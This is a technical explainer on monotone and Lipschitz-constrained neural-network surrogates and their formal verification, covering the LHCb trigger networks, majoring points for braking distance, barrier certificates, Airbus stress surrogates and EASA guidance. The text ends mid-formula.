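As a remedy, Anil and colleagues propose an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's numbers into small groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it turns (*u*, *v*) into the larger and the smaller number. Neither can change by more than the larger of the changes in *u* and *v*, so sorting doesn't stretch distances. It also keeps every number, possibly reordered. A network can now compute |*x*| with two layers of norm 1, by sorting the pair (*x*, −*x*) and keeping the larger number.

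Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks with a capped slope can approximate every function with the same cap on a closed, bounded set. A single capped linear layer can match the target function's values at any two points. We can combine two capped networks without breaking the cap by running them side by side, sorting their outputs and keeping the larger or the smaller. Taking enough maxima and minima of functions that each match the target at two points approximates the target across the whole set. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) gives related results for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input.

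The proof applies to networks that limit row sums in every layer after the first. In the first layer, the limit depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the sum of the changes in the inputs, each weight is limited individually. The proof doesn't cover networks that limit column sums in every layer, which Kitouni and colleagues used, although they had found no function that a deep enough network of that kind couldn't fit.

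Anil and colleagues also used cones with slope 1 to test how much the choice of activation matters, scoring a perfect fit as 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU scored 0.51, sorting in pairs scored 0.87, and sorting the whole layer scored 1.00.

### Making the capped network monotone

Kitouni and colleagues start from a capped network *g*, whose slope in each input lies between −λ and λ. They then add λ times the sum of the inputs that should raise the output:

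f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the chosen inputs).

For each chosen input, this adds λ to the slope, which now lies between 0 and 2λ. The slopes for the other inputs stay between −λ and λ. The function *f* is therefore monotone in the chosen inputs and has a limited slope in every input. For an input that should lower the output, the term is subtracted instead.

With λ = 1, the slope in a chosen input must lie between 0 and 2. Training therefore cannot produce the four-unit network, whose slope is −1 between 2 and 3 and 3 between 3 and 4. The correct line, *y* = *x*, is still possible, with *g* = 0.

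The design can approximate any function within its two stated limits. If a function's slopes in the chosen inputs lie between 0 and 2λ, subtracting the linear term leaves a function with slopes between −λ and λ, which a capped network can approximate.

This only works if the cap applies to each input separately. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) points out that if the cap used straight-line distance, *f* could not be flat in two monotone inputs at once. That would require *g* to have a slope of −λ in both, for a combined slope of about 1.41λ, which exceeds the cap. The function *f* would therefore always have a slope of at least 0.41λ in some direction, even where the reference function levels off.

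### Gaps and outliers

In Kitouni and colleagues' experiment with noisy data from log *x*, the capped monotone networks used λ = 1. They rose in every run, both inside the gap and beyond the data, even when the last few points suggested a fall. They were also much smoother than the ordinary networks. The guarantee already ensured that no run would fall, but the experiment showed that the networks still followed the trend of the data.

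A second test used points from a sine wave, one of which was much noisier than the rest. The ordinary networks bent sharply to reach the outlier. The networks with λ = 1 were almost unaffected by it, because no curve that shallow could reach it and still fit its neighbours.

### Selecting particle collisions at LHCb

Kitouni and colleagues designed this network for LHCb, a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. About 30 million collision events per second reach its selection software, known as the trigger, which keeps a small fraction and permanently discards the rest. LHCb mainly looks for particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. These travel about a centimetre before they decay, so their decay products start away from the collision point.

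The first-stage network scores pairs of tracks that seem to come from such a point. It has four inputs:

- the combined momentum of the two particles across the beam
- a measure of how badly the tracks fit the collision point, which is large when the decay happened far away
- the quality of the fit to a common decay point
- the distance from the collision to the decay, relative to the measurement error.

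Few of these particles live longer than about 10 picoseconds. In the simulated training data, extreme distances are more common among false candidates, so an ordinary network learned to reject any candidate at such a distance. That raises the average score but discards the longest-lived particles, which physicists particularly want to study. It would also discard undiscovered particles with even longer lives, which some theories of dark matter predict but no training set contains.

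The network that LHCb adopted has three layers of 20 units, λ = 2 and a score that must rise with momentum and distance. Its efficiency, the share of genuine decays that it keeps, was nearly constant for lifetimes above a few picoseconds. In a two-input version of the problem, these constraints lowered the efficiency averaged over all lifetimes by a few percentage points. An ensemble of monotone decision trees also kept the long-lived particles, but its jagged boundary caused sudden changes in efficiency, which complicate later measurements. The network ran four times as fast as the trees it replaced.

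LHCb's second stage uses larger networks of the same type. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes one with nine inputs, four of them monotone, and one with 17 inputs, seven of them monotone. The software resets any input more than five standard deviations from its mean to that limit, so the score is constant beyond it, as with a clipped look-up table. On a type of decay absent from the training data, the nine-input network kept more of the far-travelling particles than an unconstrained network of the same size, and did about as well on the rest. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) also reports an improvement over the decision trees used before 2022.

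Even so, efficiency dropped at the largest distances. The guarantee applies when one input rises and the others stay fixed, but particles that travel further also tend to differ in their other inputs, some of which are unconstrained, and lifetime itself isn't an input. *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026) measured the drop in simulations of today's busier conditions, where tracks from separate collisions can combine into a false long-lived candidate. For lifetimes above 4 picoseconds, the two-track network's efficiency fell by about 2.5 percentage points per picosecond. A soft penalty for dependence on lifetime reduced this to 1.1 points. The experiment also removed some of the three-track network's monotonicity requirements on momentum after 2024.

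### Choosing the cap

The mathematics works for any λ, so the analyst has to choose its value. For stopping distance *v*²/4 at speeds up to 70 metres per second, the maximum slope is 35, so λ = 17.5 is the smallest value that allows the correct function.

Suppose the analyst chooses λ = 15 instead. The estimate can then rise by at most 300 metres between 60 and 70 metres per second, while the formula rises by 325. The estimate must therefore be wrong by at least 12.5 metres at one or both of those speeds, however much data there is.

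If λ is too large, the limit on slope is useless. Suppose the network matches the reference at 60 and 62 metres per second. With λ = 17.5, its output at 61 must lie between 926 and 935 metres. With λ = 100, it could be anywhere from 900 to 961 metres, the same range that monotonicity alone guarantees.

When nobody knows the reference function's maximum slope, analysts need another way to choose λ. Delaney and colleagues chose it so that changes within the detector's measurement error wouldn't alter the score much. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) used the smallest value that didn't reduce performance on held-out data. Held-out data can't show whether the reference function is steeper elsewhere.

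Casais Vidal and colleagues trained two networks of about 500 parameters each, one to recognise muons and one to recognise electrons, and compared them with otherwise identical networks whose slope caps were too large to have any effect. In normal simulated conditions, both versions performed equally well. When the simulation moved two muon stations 20 millimetres in opposite directions, the capped network found 83% of muons and the other found 75%. When electron showers were 30% wider than normal, the capped network found 81% of electrons and the other found 76%. Both distortions were deliberately severe, and small ones hardly affected either version. A tighter cap would have helped more under severe distortion but reduced performance in normal conditions.

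### Kinks and curvature

A GroupSort network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. At a kink, the slope in a monotone input can jump from 0 to 2λ, so the network's curvature has no bound. A smooth activation doesn't guarantee low curvature either. Dividing the earlier example tanh(1000*x*) by 1,000 limits its slope to 1 but leaves a curvature of up to about 770.

One way to get continuous derivatives is to smooth the sorting. The larger of *u* and *v* becomes

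(1/β) · log((exp(βu) + exp(βv))/2),

and a matching formula replaces the smaller. *Target-Clamped Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements* (2026), which uses these functions to analyse electrical circuits, notes that they never change by more than the largest change in their inputs. A network that limits row sums therefore keeps its cap when they replace exact sorting. The smoothed version of |*x*| has the slope tanh(β*x*), which stays between −1 and 1, and its curvature peaks at β. A larger β brings it closer to |*x*| but bends it more sharply at 0.

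The slope of the smooth min-max network from the last section can also be limited. The network already has continuous derivatives, and limiting its weights on an input to *L* caps the slope in that input at *L*. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) smooths the same network with power means, which amounts to working with logarithms. Capping the slopes of the logarithms then limits percentage changes in the output instead of absolute changes.

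To bound the curvature of a deep network, we can again go layer by layer. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that if *g* feeds into *f*, then

curvature of the whole ≤ (slope of f) · (curvature of g) + (curvature of f) · (slope of g)²,

where each term stands for an upper bound. If every layer has a slope of at most 1, the curvatures simply add up, so five layers with curvatures of at most 10 give at most 50. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also computes such a bound from the weights, for activations whose first and second derivatives are bounded. Entesari and colleagues add theirs to the training loss as a penalty, which reduces the curvature without fixing a limit in advance. The bound they compute from the final weights is still a proof.

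### What the cap costs in accuracy

On five of the benchmark tasks from the last section, Nolte and colleagues report results close to those of the best networks with sign constraints:

| Task | Capped monotone network | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffending | 69.3% correct | 37 |
| Blog comments | error 0.155 | 177 |
| Loan default | 65.4% correct | 753 |
| Fuel consumption | squared error 7.6 | not reported |
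| Heart disease | 90% correct | not reported |

The blog-comment network used only a few important inputs. With all 276, it needed 2,225 parameters and its error was slightly higher, at 0.160.

Most of these tasks, including those at LHCb, are classification, where a cap on slope is less restrictive. Dividing a classifier's score by 100 makes it 100 times less steep without changing its sign, which determines the predicted class. A surrogate has to match the reference function's values, so its output can't be scaled down this way. If the cap is below the reference function's maximum slope, the surrogate must be inaccurate somewhere.

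Networks with a slope limit can also be harder to train. Kitouni and colleagues note that the usual random starting weights don't suit them. Batch normalisation, a common training aid that divides a layer's values by their spread, can push the slope above the limit when the spread is small.

A recent theoretical result suggests that a cap on a network's slope need not slow learning if the cap is high enough. In *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026) study reference functions with *q* inputs and α bounded derivatives. The capped network that best fits *n* noisy data points has an average squared error of order *n*^(−2α/(2α+*q*)), apart from logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a faster rate across all such functions. With fifteen inputs and α = 2, halving the error takes about 27 times as much data, with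 or without the cap.

For α above 1, the cap in this result stays fixed as the network grows, but it may be larger than the reference function's own maximum slope. The result also assumes that training finds the best fit, which gradient descent may not do. With fifteen inputs and α = 2, the approximation theorem requires the depth to grow at least as fast as the twelfth power of the width, whereas LHCb uses only three to five layers.

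## What can a verifier conclude once the shape is guaranteed?

If a surrogate is monotone in all its inputs, its lowest and highest outputs on a box are its values at two opposite corners. A verifier can therefore bound the surrogate's output over the whole box with two evaluations, whether or not the box contains any data.

### The range of the surrogate on a box

Let *l* be the corner where every input is at its lower limit, and *u* the corner where every input is at its upper limit. If *f* never decreases in any input, then

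f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u)

for every *x* in the box. The surrogate reaches both values, so no narrower range would be correct. For an input that should lower the output, the two limits swap places.

Suppose a surrogate for stopping distance follows the formula *v*²/(2*b*). The speed reading *v* is 65 metres per second, give or take 1, and the estimated deceleration *b* is 1.8 metres per second squared, give or take 0.1. The shortest distance comes from the lowest speed and the highest deceleration, 64²/(2 × 1.9), or 1,078 metres. The longest is 66²/(2 × 1.7), or 1,281 metres.

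Finding the highest output of an ordinary ReLU network on a box takes the same kind of search as finding its lowest slope, with up to two cases for each undecided unit. If the network is monotone by construction, extra units only make each evaluation slower.

With a bound on the slopes, a verifier can calculate a range for the whole box from a single evaluation at its centre. In the example, the estimate changes by at most 38.8 metres for each metre per second of speed and 754 metres for each unit of deceleration within the box. The estimate at the centre is 1,174 metres, so every estimate in the box lies within 114 metres of it, between 1,059 and 1,288. This range is valid but slightly wider than the exact one.

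If the surrogate is only partially monotone, the verifier still has to search over the non-monotone inputs, but this can be easy. For example, on an aircraft with two brakes on each side, the left-right difference in burst brakes has only five possible values, so ten evaluations would bound the output if every other input were monotone.

### From the surrogate's shape to its error

A surrogate's error can be arbitrarily large even when its output stays within a known range. Suppose the surrogate *f*(*x*) = *x* + 2, which is monotone with a slope of 1, matches the reference function at the only two tested inputs, with values of 4 at *x* = 2 and 10 at *x* = 8. Between those inputs, the reference function could rise to a peak of any height, so the correct value at *x* = 5 could be 7,000 even though the surrogate returns 7.

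Assumptions about the reference function's own shape narrow the possibilities:

| Known about the reference function, besides the two points | Possible values at x = 3 | Possible values at x = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | any | any |
| Monotone | 4 to 10 | 4 to 10 |
| Slope at most 1.5 in size | 2.5 to 5.5 | 5.5 to 8.5 |
| Both | 4 to 5.5 | 5.5 to 8.5 |

The reference function can rise by at most 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 between *x* = 2 and *x* = 5, so its value at *x* = 5 is at most 8.5. It also has to reach 10 by *x* = 8, so its value at *x* = 5 is at least 5.5. Monotonicity doesn't narrow this range, but it halves the range of possible values at *x* = 3.

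The lowest and highest possible values at every input form an envelope around the reference function. Beliakov (2026), in *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU*, writes its two edges for a slope bound *M* as

upper(x) = minₖ (yₖ + M · distance from xₖ to x)
lower(x) = maxₖ (yₖ − M · distance from xₖ to x),

where the *y*ₖ are the reference values at the data points *x*ₖ. The prediction halfway between the edges has the smallest possible worst-case error. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* explains why no other prediction can do better, in a short argument. Both edges pass through the data and respect the slope bound, so either one could be the reference function. Any prediction is therefore wrong by at least half the width of the envelope for one of them.

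In the example, the best prediction at *x* = 5 is 7, and its guaranteed error is 1.5. A larger network or longer training can't reduce that figure, because it depends only on the data and the assumptions. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, call this limit the radius of information.

New data can reduce the guaranteed error. If the verifier runs the reference function at *x* = 5 and gets 7, the guaranteed error falls to 0.75 in both halves of the gap. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) proves that, for a fixed slope bound, adding data points never widens the envelope.

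A tighter slope bound also narrows the envelope, provided the bound is true. In the middle of the gap, the envelope's width is the slope bound times the length of the gap, minus the rise between the two points, which here is 1.5 × 6 − 6 = 3. A bound of 2 gives a range of 4 to 10 at *x* = 5, the same as monotonicity alone. If the bound is 1, the width is zero and the reference function must be a straight line across the gap.

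This makes it risky to estimate the bound from the data. The steepest slope between data points is a lower limit on the true slope bound, and a guarantee needs an upper limit. Beliakov's LipFit software can compute the smallest slope bound consistent with a dataset. For the two points in the example, that bound is 1, so an engineer who used it would conclude that the value at *x* = 5 is exactly 7.

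### Combining both shapes with several inputs

With several inputs, Beliakov uses monotonicity to tighten the envelope by counting only the input changes that could make the bound worse. Suppose the reference stopping distance is 930 metres at 61 metres per second and 60 tonnes, and changes by at most 35 metres per metre per second and 12 metres per tonne. At 59 metres per second and 62 tonnes, the slope bounds alone give an upper limit of 930 + 70 + 24 = 1,024 metres. But a lower speed can't lengthen the stop, so only the two extra tonnes count, and the limit is 930 + 24 = 954 metres.

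Beliakov's halfway prediction is itself a surrogate with both shape guarantees. It needs no training, but every prediction compares the new input with all the data points, so the device has to store them all. For a smaller surrogate, such as a monotone network, the verifier can bound the error one box at a time. If the surrogate *f* and the reference function *r* are both monotone, then everywhere in a box with corners *l* and *u*,

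f(l) − r(u) ≤ f(x) − r(x) ≤ f(u) − r(l).

Suppose the surrogate and the reference function both increase with speed, and both return 900 metres at 60 metres per second and 961 metres at 62. The surrogate's error between those speeds is then at most 61 metres. If the reference function's slope is also at most 35, and the surrogate's design caps its slope at 40, the error is at most 17 metres. This tighter bound requires both the surrogate's guarantee and the assumption about the reference function.

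### The cost of relying on a slope bound

Suppose a reference function has six inputs, each between 0 and 1, and a slope bound of 1, with distance measured as the largest change in any one input. The verifier wants enough test points that the function's value at any input is within 0.05 of its value at the nearest test point. Each point then covers a cube with sides of 0.1, so a grid with ten points along each input, or a million points in total, is enough.

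Each cube holds a millionth of the volume, so fewer than a million points would leave some input uncovered, however they were placed. If all the test results were equal, the reference function at that input could be more than 0.05 higher or lower than those results.

At one second per run, a million runs take 12 days. With fifteen inputs, the same tolerance needs 10¹⁵ runs, or about 32 million years. Halving the tolerance with six inputs multiplies the number of runs by 64.

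The number of grid points also depends on how distance is measured. If the slope bound of 1 refers to straight-line distance, a regular grid needs 25 points per input, or 244 million in total. If the bound applies to each input separately, the grid needs 60 points per input, or 47 billion in total. If the surrogate matches the reference function at every grid point and has the same slope bound, its error is guaranteed to be at most 0.1, because the two functions can move in opposite directions, each by up to 0.05 from its value at the nearest grid point.

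If we know only a slope bound, no training method avoids exponential growth in the number of evaluations as inputs are added. Krieg and Ullrich use slope-bounded functions to introduce this problem, called the curse of dimensionality. *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* (2026) proves a similar result for storage. For small enough errors, approximations of the hardest functions with *d* inputs and slope bound *L* need on the order of (*L*/error)^*d* bits. This lower limit holds however the approximation is encoded, so it applies to neural networks as well as tables.

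### Monotonicity alone has a similar problem

A monotone reference function may jump, and no finite number of tests can locate a jump exactly. If the function jumps from 0 to 1, a gap always remains between the largest tested input where it returned 0 and the smallest where it returned 1. Any prediction inside that gap could be wrong by at least 0.5.

Even the function's average is difficult to pin down. Hinrichs, Novak and Woźniakowski (2010), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Monotone and Convex Functions of Many Variables*, consider monotone functions whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose every test returns 0 if its inputs average less than a half, and 1 otherwise. When a test returns 0, monotonicity forces the function to be 0 at every point that is no higher in any input. With *d* inputs, those points fill at most 1/2^*d* of the volume. The same holds for the points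 above a test that returned 1. After *n* tests, the function could still be all 0 or all 1 on the rest of the domain, so the guaranteed error of any estimate of the average is at least

½ · (1 − n/2^d).

With fifteen inputs, the smallest error in the average that 10,000 tests can guarantee for every monotone function is 0.35. Random sampling with as many tests would typically estimate the same average to within 0.01, but its error is small only with high probability.

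### Majoring points: a surrogate that never underestimates

For braking distance, only underestimates are dangerous. A guarantee against underestimates is possible even if the reference function jumps, as long as it is monotone. Gauffriau and colleagues construct this guarantee from "majoring points", which are pairs of an input *a* and a value *b*. Any monotone function that returns at least *b* at *a* for every pair is at least as large as the reference function throughout the domain.

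The method has four steps:

1. Cover the input domain with boxes.
2. Run the reference function at the top corner of each box, where every input is highest.
3. Train a monotone network to return at least that value at the *bottom* corner of the same box.
4. Evaluate the trained network at every bottom corner to confirm that it does.

For any input *x* in a box, this gives

network(x) ≥ network(bottom) ≥ reference(top) ≥ reference(x).

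The first inequality holds because the network is monotone by construction. Step 4 checks the second directly. The third follows from the assumption that the reference function is monotone. The proof doesn't depend on how well training went or on what the network does between the checked points.

If the network falls short at some bottom corner, Gauffriau and colleagues suggest training a larger network. A simpler repair is to raise the final offset by the largest shortfall, which lifts every output equally and keeps the network monotone.

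The method makes the surrogate conservative by an amount that depends on box size. For the stopping distance *v*²/4 and a box from 60 to 62 metres per second, the network must return at least 961 metres at 60, which is 61 metres more than the true value of 900. With boxes half a metre per second wide, the excess at 60 falls to 15 metres.

A regular grid of small boxes needs too many points when there are many inputs, so Gauffriau and colleagues also split boxes adaptively. The program starts with one box around the whole domain and halves it along every input. It stops splitting a box when the reference function rises by less than a chosen amount from bottom to top, or when the box is very small. The boxes end up smallest where the function is steep or jumps. On a test function with two inputs, a regular grid used 22,500 points, while adaptive splitting used 14,898 at one setting and 3,315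 at a coarser one. In the worst case, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

If the reference function can't be run again, the program can replace its value at a top corner with the smallest reference value among existing data points that are at least as high as the corner in every input. Because the reference function is monotonic, this replacement is never lower than the function's true value at the corner.

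### The braking-distance results

Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs, which Ducoffe presents as a braking-distance problem. During flight, the aircraft compares the estimate with a threshold and acts only if the estimate is low enough. An overestimate makes the aircraft act less often, but never causes it to act when the reference function's value is too high.

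All the networks had the same size:

| Training target | Typical error | Test points overestimated | Proof for the whole domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference values | 3.3 | 65.1% | no |
| Reference values plus 300 | 302.6 | 100% | no |
| Majoring points from a grid | 309.3 | 100% | yes |
| Majoring points adapted to the data | 445.7 | not reported | yes |

The proof adds almost no error compared with adding 300 to every training value, but the typical error is nearly a hundred times that of the most accurate network. Most of this error comes from the boxes rather than the network, because the reference function rises by 263 on average from the bottom to the top of a box and the network has to allow for that rise. Halving the sides of the boxes would reduce the error but take 64 times as many runs, or about 9.6 million instead of 150,000.

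The network stores 17,088 numbers, about a ninth of the 150,000 reference values in the dataset. Its size doesn't depend on the number of majoring points, so a finer cover would take more computing before the flight but no more memory on board.

An engineer with enough memory could skip the network and store the top-corner values in a table. The table would also never underestimate, and would be at least as accurate, since the network must stay above it. In a test with one input, the table's typical error was 0.10 and the network's was 0.23. Reversing the method gives a surrogate that never overestimates, and the two surrogates together enclose the reference value in an interval.

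### Monotone barrier certificates

Some reference functions describe one step of a process, taking the present state and an input and returning the next state. A verifier must then determine whether the process can ever reach an unsafe state. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* shows how to prove that it can't, for monotone systems with thousands of state variables.

The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function *B* of the state with three thresholds γ ≤ δ < η, such that

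- *B* is at most γ at every starting state
- *B* is at least η at every unsafe state
- if *B* is at most δ, it is still at most δ after the next step.

The process starts with *B* at most δ, no step can take *B* above δ, and *B* is above δ in every unsafe state. The process therefore never becomes unsafe.

The method assumes that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable of the next state. It also assumes that every state above an unsafe one is unsafe. Traffic density is an example, since a jammed road stays jammed when cars are added. The verifier must be able to run a simulator from any chosen state, but it doesn't need the system's equations.

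Under these assumptions, the system is safe exactly when a *monotone* barrier certificate exists. If the system is safe, we can construct one from the set of all reachable states and all states below them. Let *B* be low on this set and high everywhere else, which makes it monotone. The set contains no unsafe state, because the reachable state above it would be unsafe too. A step from any state in the set stays in the set, because the dynamics are monotone and so the new state lies below the next step of a reachable state.

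The next move is to cover the state space with boxes and check only their corners. *B* must be at most γ at the top corner of each box of starting states, and at least η at the bottom corner of each unsafe box. For every box, the verifier also checks that

if B(bottom) ≤ δ, then B(step(top)) ≤ δ.

If any state *x* in the box has *B*(*x*) ≤ δ, then *B*(bottom) ≤ *B*(*x*) ≤ δ, so the check gives *B*(step(top)) ≤ δ. Since *B* and the system are both monotone, *B*(step(*x*)) ≤ *B*(step(top)) ≤ δ. As with majoring points, finitely many checks cover a continuous domain. If unknown disturbances affect the system, the verifier covers their range with boxes too.

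Training minimises the squared violations of these checks. When the loss reaches zero, the network is a valid certificate, because monotonicity extends each check to the whole box.

### Max-Monotone Networks and longer steps

Large boxes often fail the one-step check because the top corner can be far above the bottom one. The method therefore also allows certificates based on *K* steps, which require that if *B* has been at most δ for *K* successive states, it is at most δ for the next one. For a road with two segments, four boxes were enough with *K* = 100, and training took 0.05 seconds, whereas the certificate with *K* = 1 needed 103,000 boxes.

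To represent *B*, the paper introduces Max-Monotone Networks, a variant of Sill's min-max design:

B(x) = minⱼ Nⱼ(gⱼ(x)).

Each *g*ⱼ is the maximum of several linear functions with non-negative weights, except *g*₀, which is the largest state variable. Each *N*ⱼ is a small monotone network with one input. These networks can approximate every continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on the unit box. The term *g*₀ suits unsafe sets where at least one variable exceeds its limit, such as a traffic jam on any segment of a road. On two large benchmarks, neither a network with non-negative weights nor an ordinary min-max network produced a certificate within 12 hours, although the paper notes that this doesn't prove they can't represent one.

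| System | State variables | Simulator samples | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Population model | 2,000 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Ribosomes moving along RNA | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |
| Coupled oscillators on a power-grid test network | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

All these runs were done on a laptop. A method based on slope bounds needed a million samples for a population model with two variables. With 50 variables, it would have needed at least 2⁵⁰ samples, and it ran out of memory.

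The paper proves that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with the number of variables if the number of boxes stays fixed, but some systems may need many small boxes. Training may also never reach zero loss, in which case the program reports failure.

The largest benchmark is easier than its size suggests. The task was to find a controller that keeps every oscillator's angle below π/8 when all of them start below π/16. Without any control, angles that start equal stay constant, because the oscillators don't pull on each other. By monotonicity, angles that start below π/16 therefore stay below π/16, so a controller that does nothing solves the task. An engineer who knew the equations could prove this in two lines. The benchmark shows that the method can handle very many variables using only a simulator, but not that it can solve equally large problems that are hard to control.

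A failed search doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for monotone systems with two simplified finite models, one cautious and one optimistic. A controller for the cautious model can be adapted to the real system. If no controller exists for the optimistic model, none exists for the real system. The verifier can shrink the undecided gap between the two models by using a finer grid.

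A surrogate can also replace the simulator. The certificate then applies to the surrogate's behaviour, which may differ from the real system's. But if the surrogate is monotone and never underestimates any variable in the next state, a one-step certificate also holds for the real system, because *B* is no higher at the real next state than at the surrogate's.

### If the reference function is not monotone

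The surrogate's own guarantee depends only on its design or its weights, so its two-corner range is correct for any reference function. Conclusions about its error, however, can fail when the reference function is not monotone. Suppose the reference stopping distance is 900 metres at 60 metres per second and 961 at 62, with a peak of 1,000 at 61. A monotone network that returns 961 metres throughout this box passes the majoring-points check but underestimates the peak by 39 metres.

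If a verifier cannot assume the reference function is monotone, it can use a bound on the function's slope instead. Within a box, the function exceeds its value at the top corner by at most the slope bound times the box's width, summed over the inputs if each has its own bound. Adding that margin to the network's output restores the guarantee. For example, a slope bound of 40 and boxes half a metre per second wide give a margin of 20 metres. The margin may be too large to be useful if there are many inputs or the slope bound is high.

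One pair of runs in which the higher inputs give the lower output disproves monotonicity, but data can't prove it. With fifteen inputs, a dataset of 10,000 random points contains only about 3,000 pairs in which one point is at least as high as the other in every input. The two points in a pair usually lie far apart, so comparing them would miss a small dip in between. Raising one input slightly from many different starting points is a more sensitive test.

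Sometimes the function is monotone on only part of the domain. For example, *x*² increases only when *x* is above zero. Beliakov's software lets the user specify a range for each input where the direction is unknown, and applies monotonicity only outside that range. Gauffriau and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes transform the original inputs into features in which the reference function is monotone, and apply the method to those features.

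For systems that change over time, reversing the sign of some state variables is often enough to make the system monotone. Saoud and colleagues' test for this requires that each variable's effect on each other variable have a fixed sign, and that every closed loop of effects contain an even number of negative ones. A predator-prey system fails the test because more prey leads to more predators, but more predators lead to fewer prey. That loop has one negative effect, and one remains however the signs are reversed.

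*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) handles such cases by splitting the system into monotone parts. The part that updates the prey takes the negative of the number of predators as an input, so that its output rises with every input. Corner checks provide a certificate for each part, and if the connections between the parts satisfy a matrix inequality, the certificates combine into a proof for the whole system. The verifier still has to know the sign of every effect, and that the sign never changes.

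## How are surrogates verified in practice, and what do aviation authorities ask?

Aircraft makers often plan structural maintenance as if every aircraft in a fleet had the same demanding flight history. Airbus wants to adapt the plan to each aircraft, which requires an estimate of the stresses its parts have gone through. Full simulations are too slow for this, so the company is developing neural surrogates that predict stress from loads. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) describe how they checked some early prototypes.

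### The Airbus stress surrogate

Each prototype takes 216 loads and predicts 81 stresses. It has two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units, with about 77,000 weights and offsets in total. The engineers required the network to be locally stable. If each load at a test point varies independently by up to 5%, every predicted stress must stay within 5% of the original prediction, or within 1 unit if that prediction was between −10 and 10.

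They checked 1,000 test points in three steps:

1. An attack repeatedly moves the loads, within their 5% limits, in the direction that changes one stress fastest. If any of the 81 stresses leaves its limits, the point is unstable.
2. If the attack fails, a program encloses each ReLU between straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. This gives a range for every stress. If all the ranges fit within the limits, the point is stable.
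3. If the ranges are too wide to decide, an exact search by mixed-integer programming settles the question.

| | Trained for 2 epochs | Trained for 500 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unstable, found by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved stable by bound propagation | 554 | 529 |
| Proved stable by exact search | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three steps | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for exact search alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

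The attack found every unstable point, and the exact search added little. Training for more epochs (passes through the training data) didn't make the network more stable, and it made the proofs slower.

In a November 2024 talk, Ducoffe put the unstable share at about 45% and described ways to retrain the network. Data augmentation adds the inputs found by an attack to the training data, labelled with either the original reference values or the network's own predictions moved back inside the limits. Certified training runs bound propagation during training and penalises output ranges that extend beyond the limits. With separate certified networks for five problematic outputs, attacks succeeded 5–10% less often than on the earlier models, but the networks were still not stable everywhere.

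Some of the instability may come from the requirement rather than the network. Suppose the true stress is 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, which equals 20 at *x*₁ = 10 and *x*₂ = 5. If *x*₁ rises by 5% and *x*₂ falls by 5%, the stress rises by 10% to 22, so even a perfect linear surrogate fails. For a linear formula without a constant term, the largest possible change is 5% of |a₁x₁| + … + |a_d x_d|. Above the 10-unit threshold, the formula therefore passes only if no two terms have opposite signs. Loads on a wing often partly cancel, since lift bends the wing upwards and fuel weight bends it downwards. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest looking into looser limits.

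They also acknowledge that they checked only a finite number of points. If each load can lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, a 5% neighbourhood spans at most a tenth of each load's range, so 1,000 neighbourhoods cover at most 10⁻²¹³ of the input box. Real loads vary together and occupy a much smaller region of that box. But the test points had the same distribution as the training data, so the study did not examine regions without data.

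### What EASA's guidance asks

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. It lists objectives for companies seeking approval for machine learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them. The objectives are a basis for later rules. For now, EASA accepts no machine learning at assurance levels A and B, the two levels where failures have the worst consequences.

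The applicant must define an operational design domain, which is a set of operating parameters with a range for each. The domain isn't always a box, because the range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. A shape guarantee for a box still applies if the box contains the whole domain. The applicant must also write requirements for monitoring the domain during operation and for detecting inputs unlike the training data.

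The data must cover this domain. EASA suggests dividing the input space into small boxes and counting the data points in each. With three intervals for each of fifteen inputs, there are 14.3 million boxes, so 10,000 data points would leave more than 99.9% of them empty. Splitting each of the Airbus network's 216 inputs just once would give about 10⁶⁵ boxes. EASA also suggests projecting the data onto two or three dimensions and looking for empty areas, but a gap in the full space may not show up in the projection. It expects most assessments of coverage to need extensive expert judgement. It makes one allowance for surrogates, whose test data may come entirely from the high-fidelity model instead of real measurements.

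The applicant must also give a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. One example in the guidance is

gap < √((D · log(2N/D) + log(1/δ)) / N),

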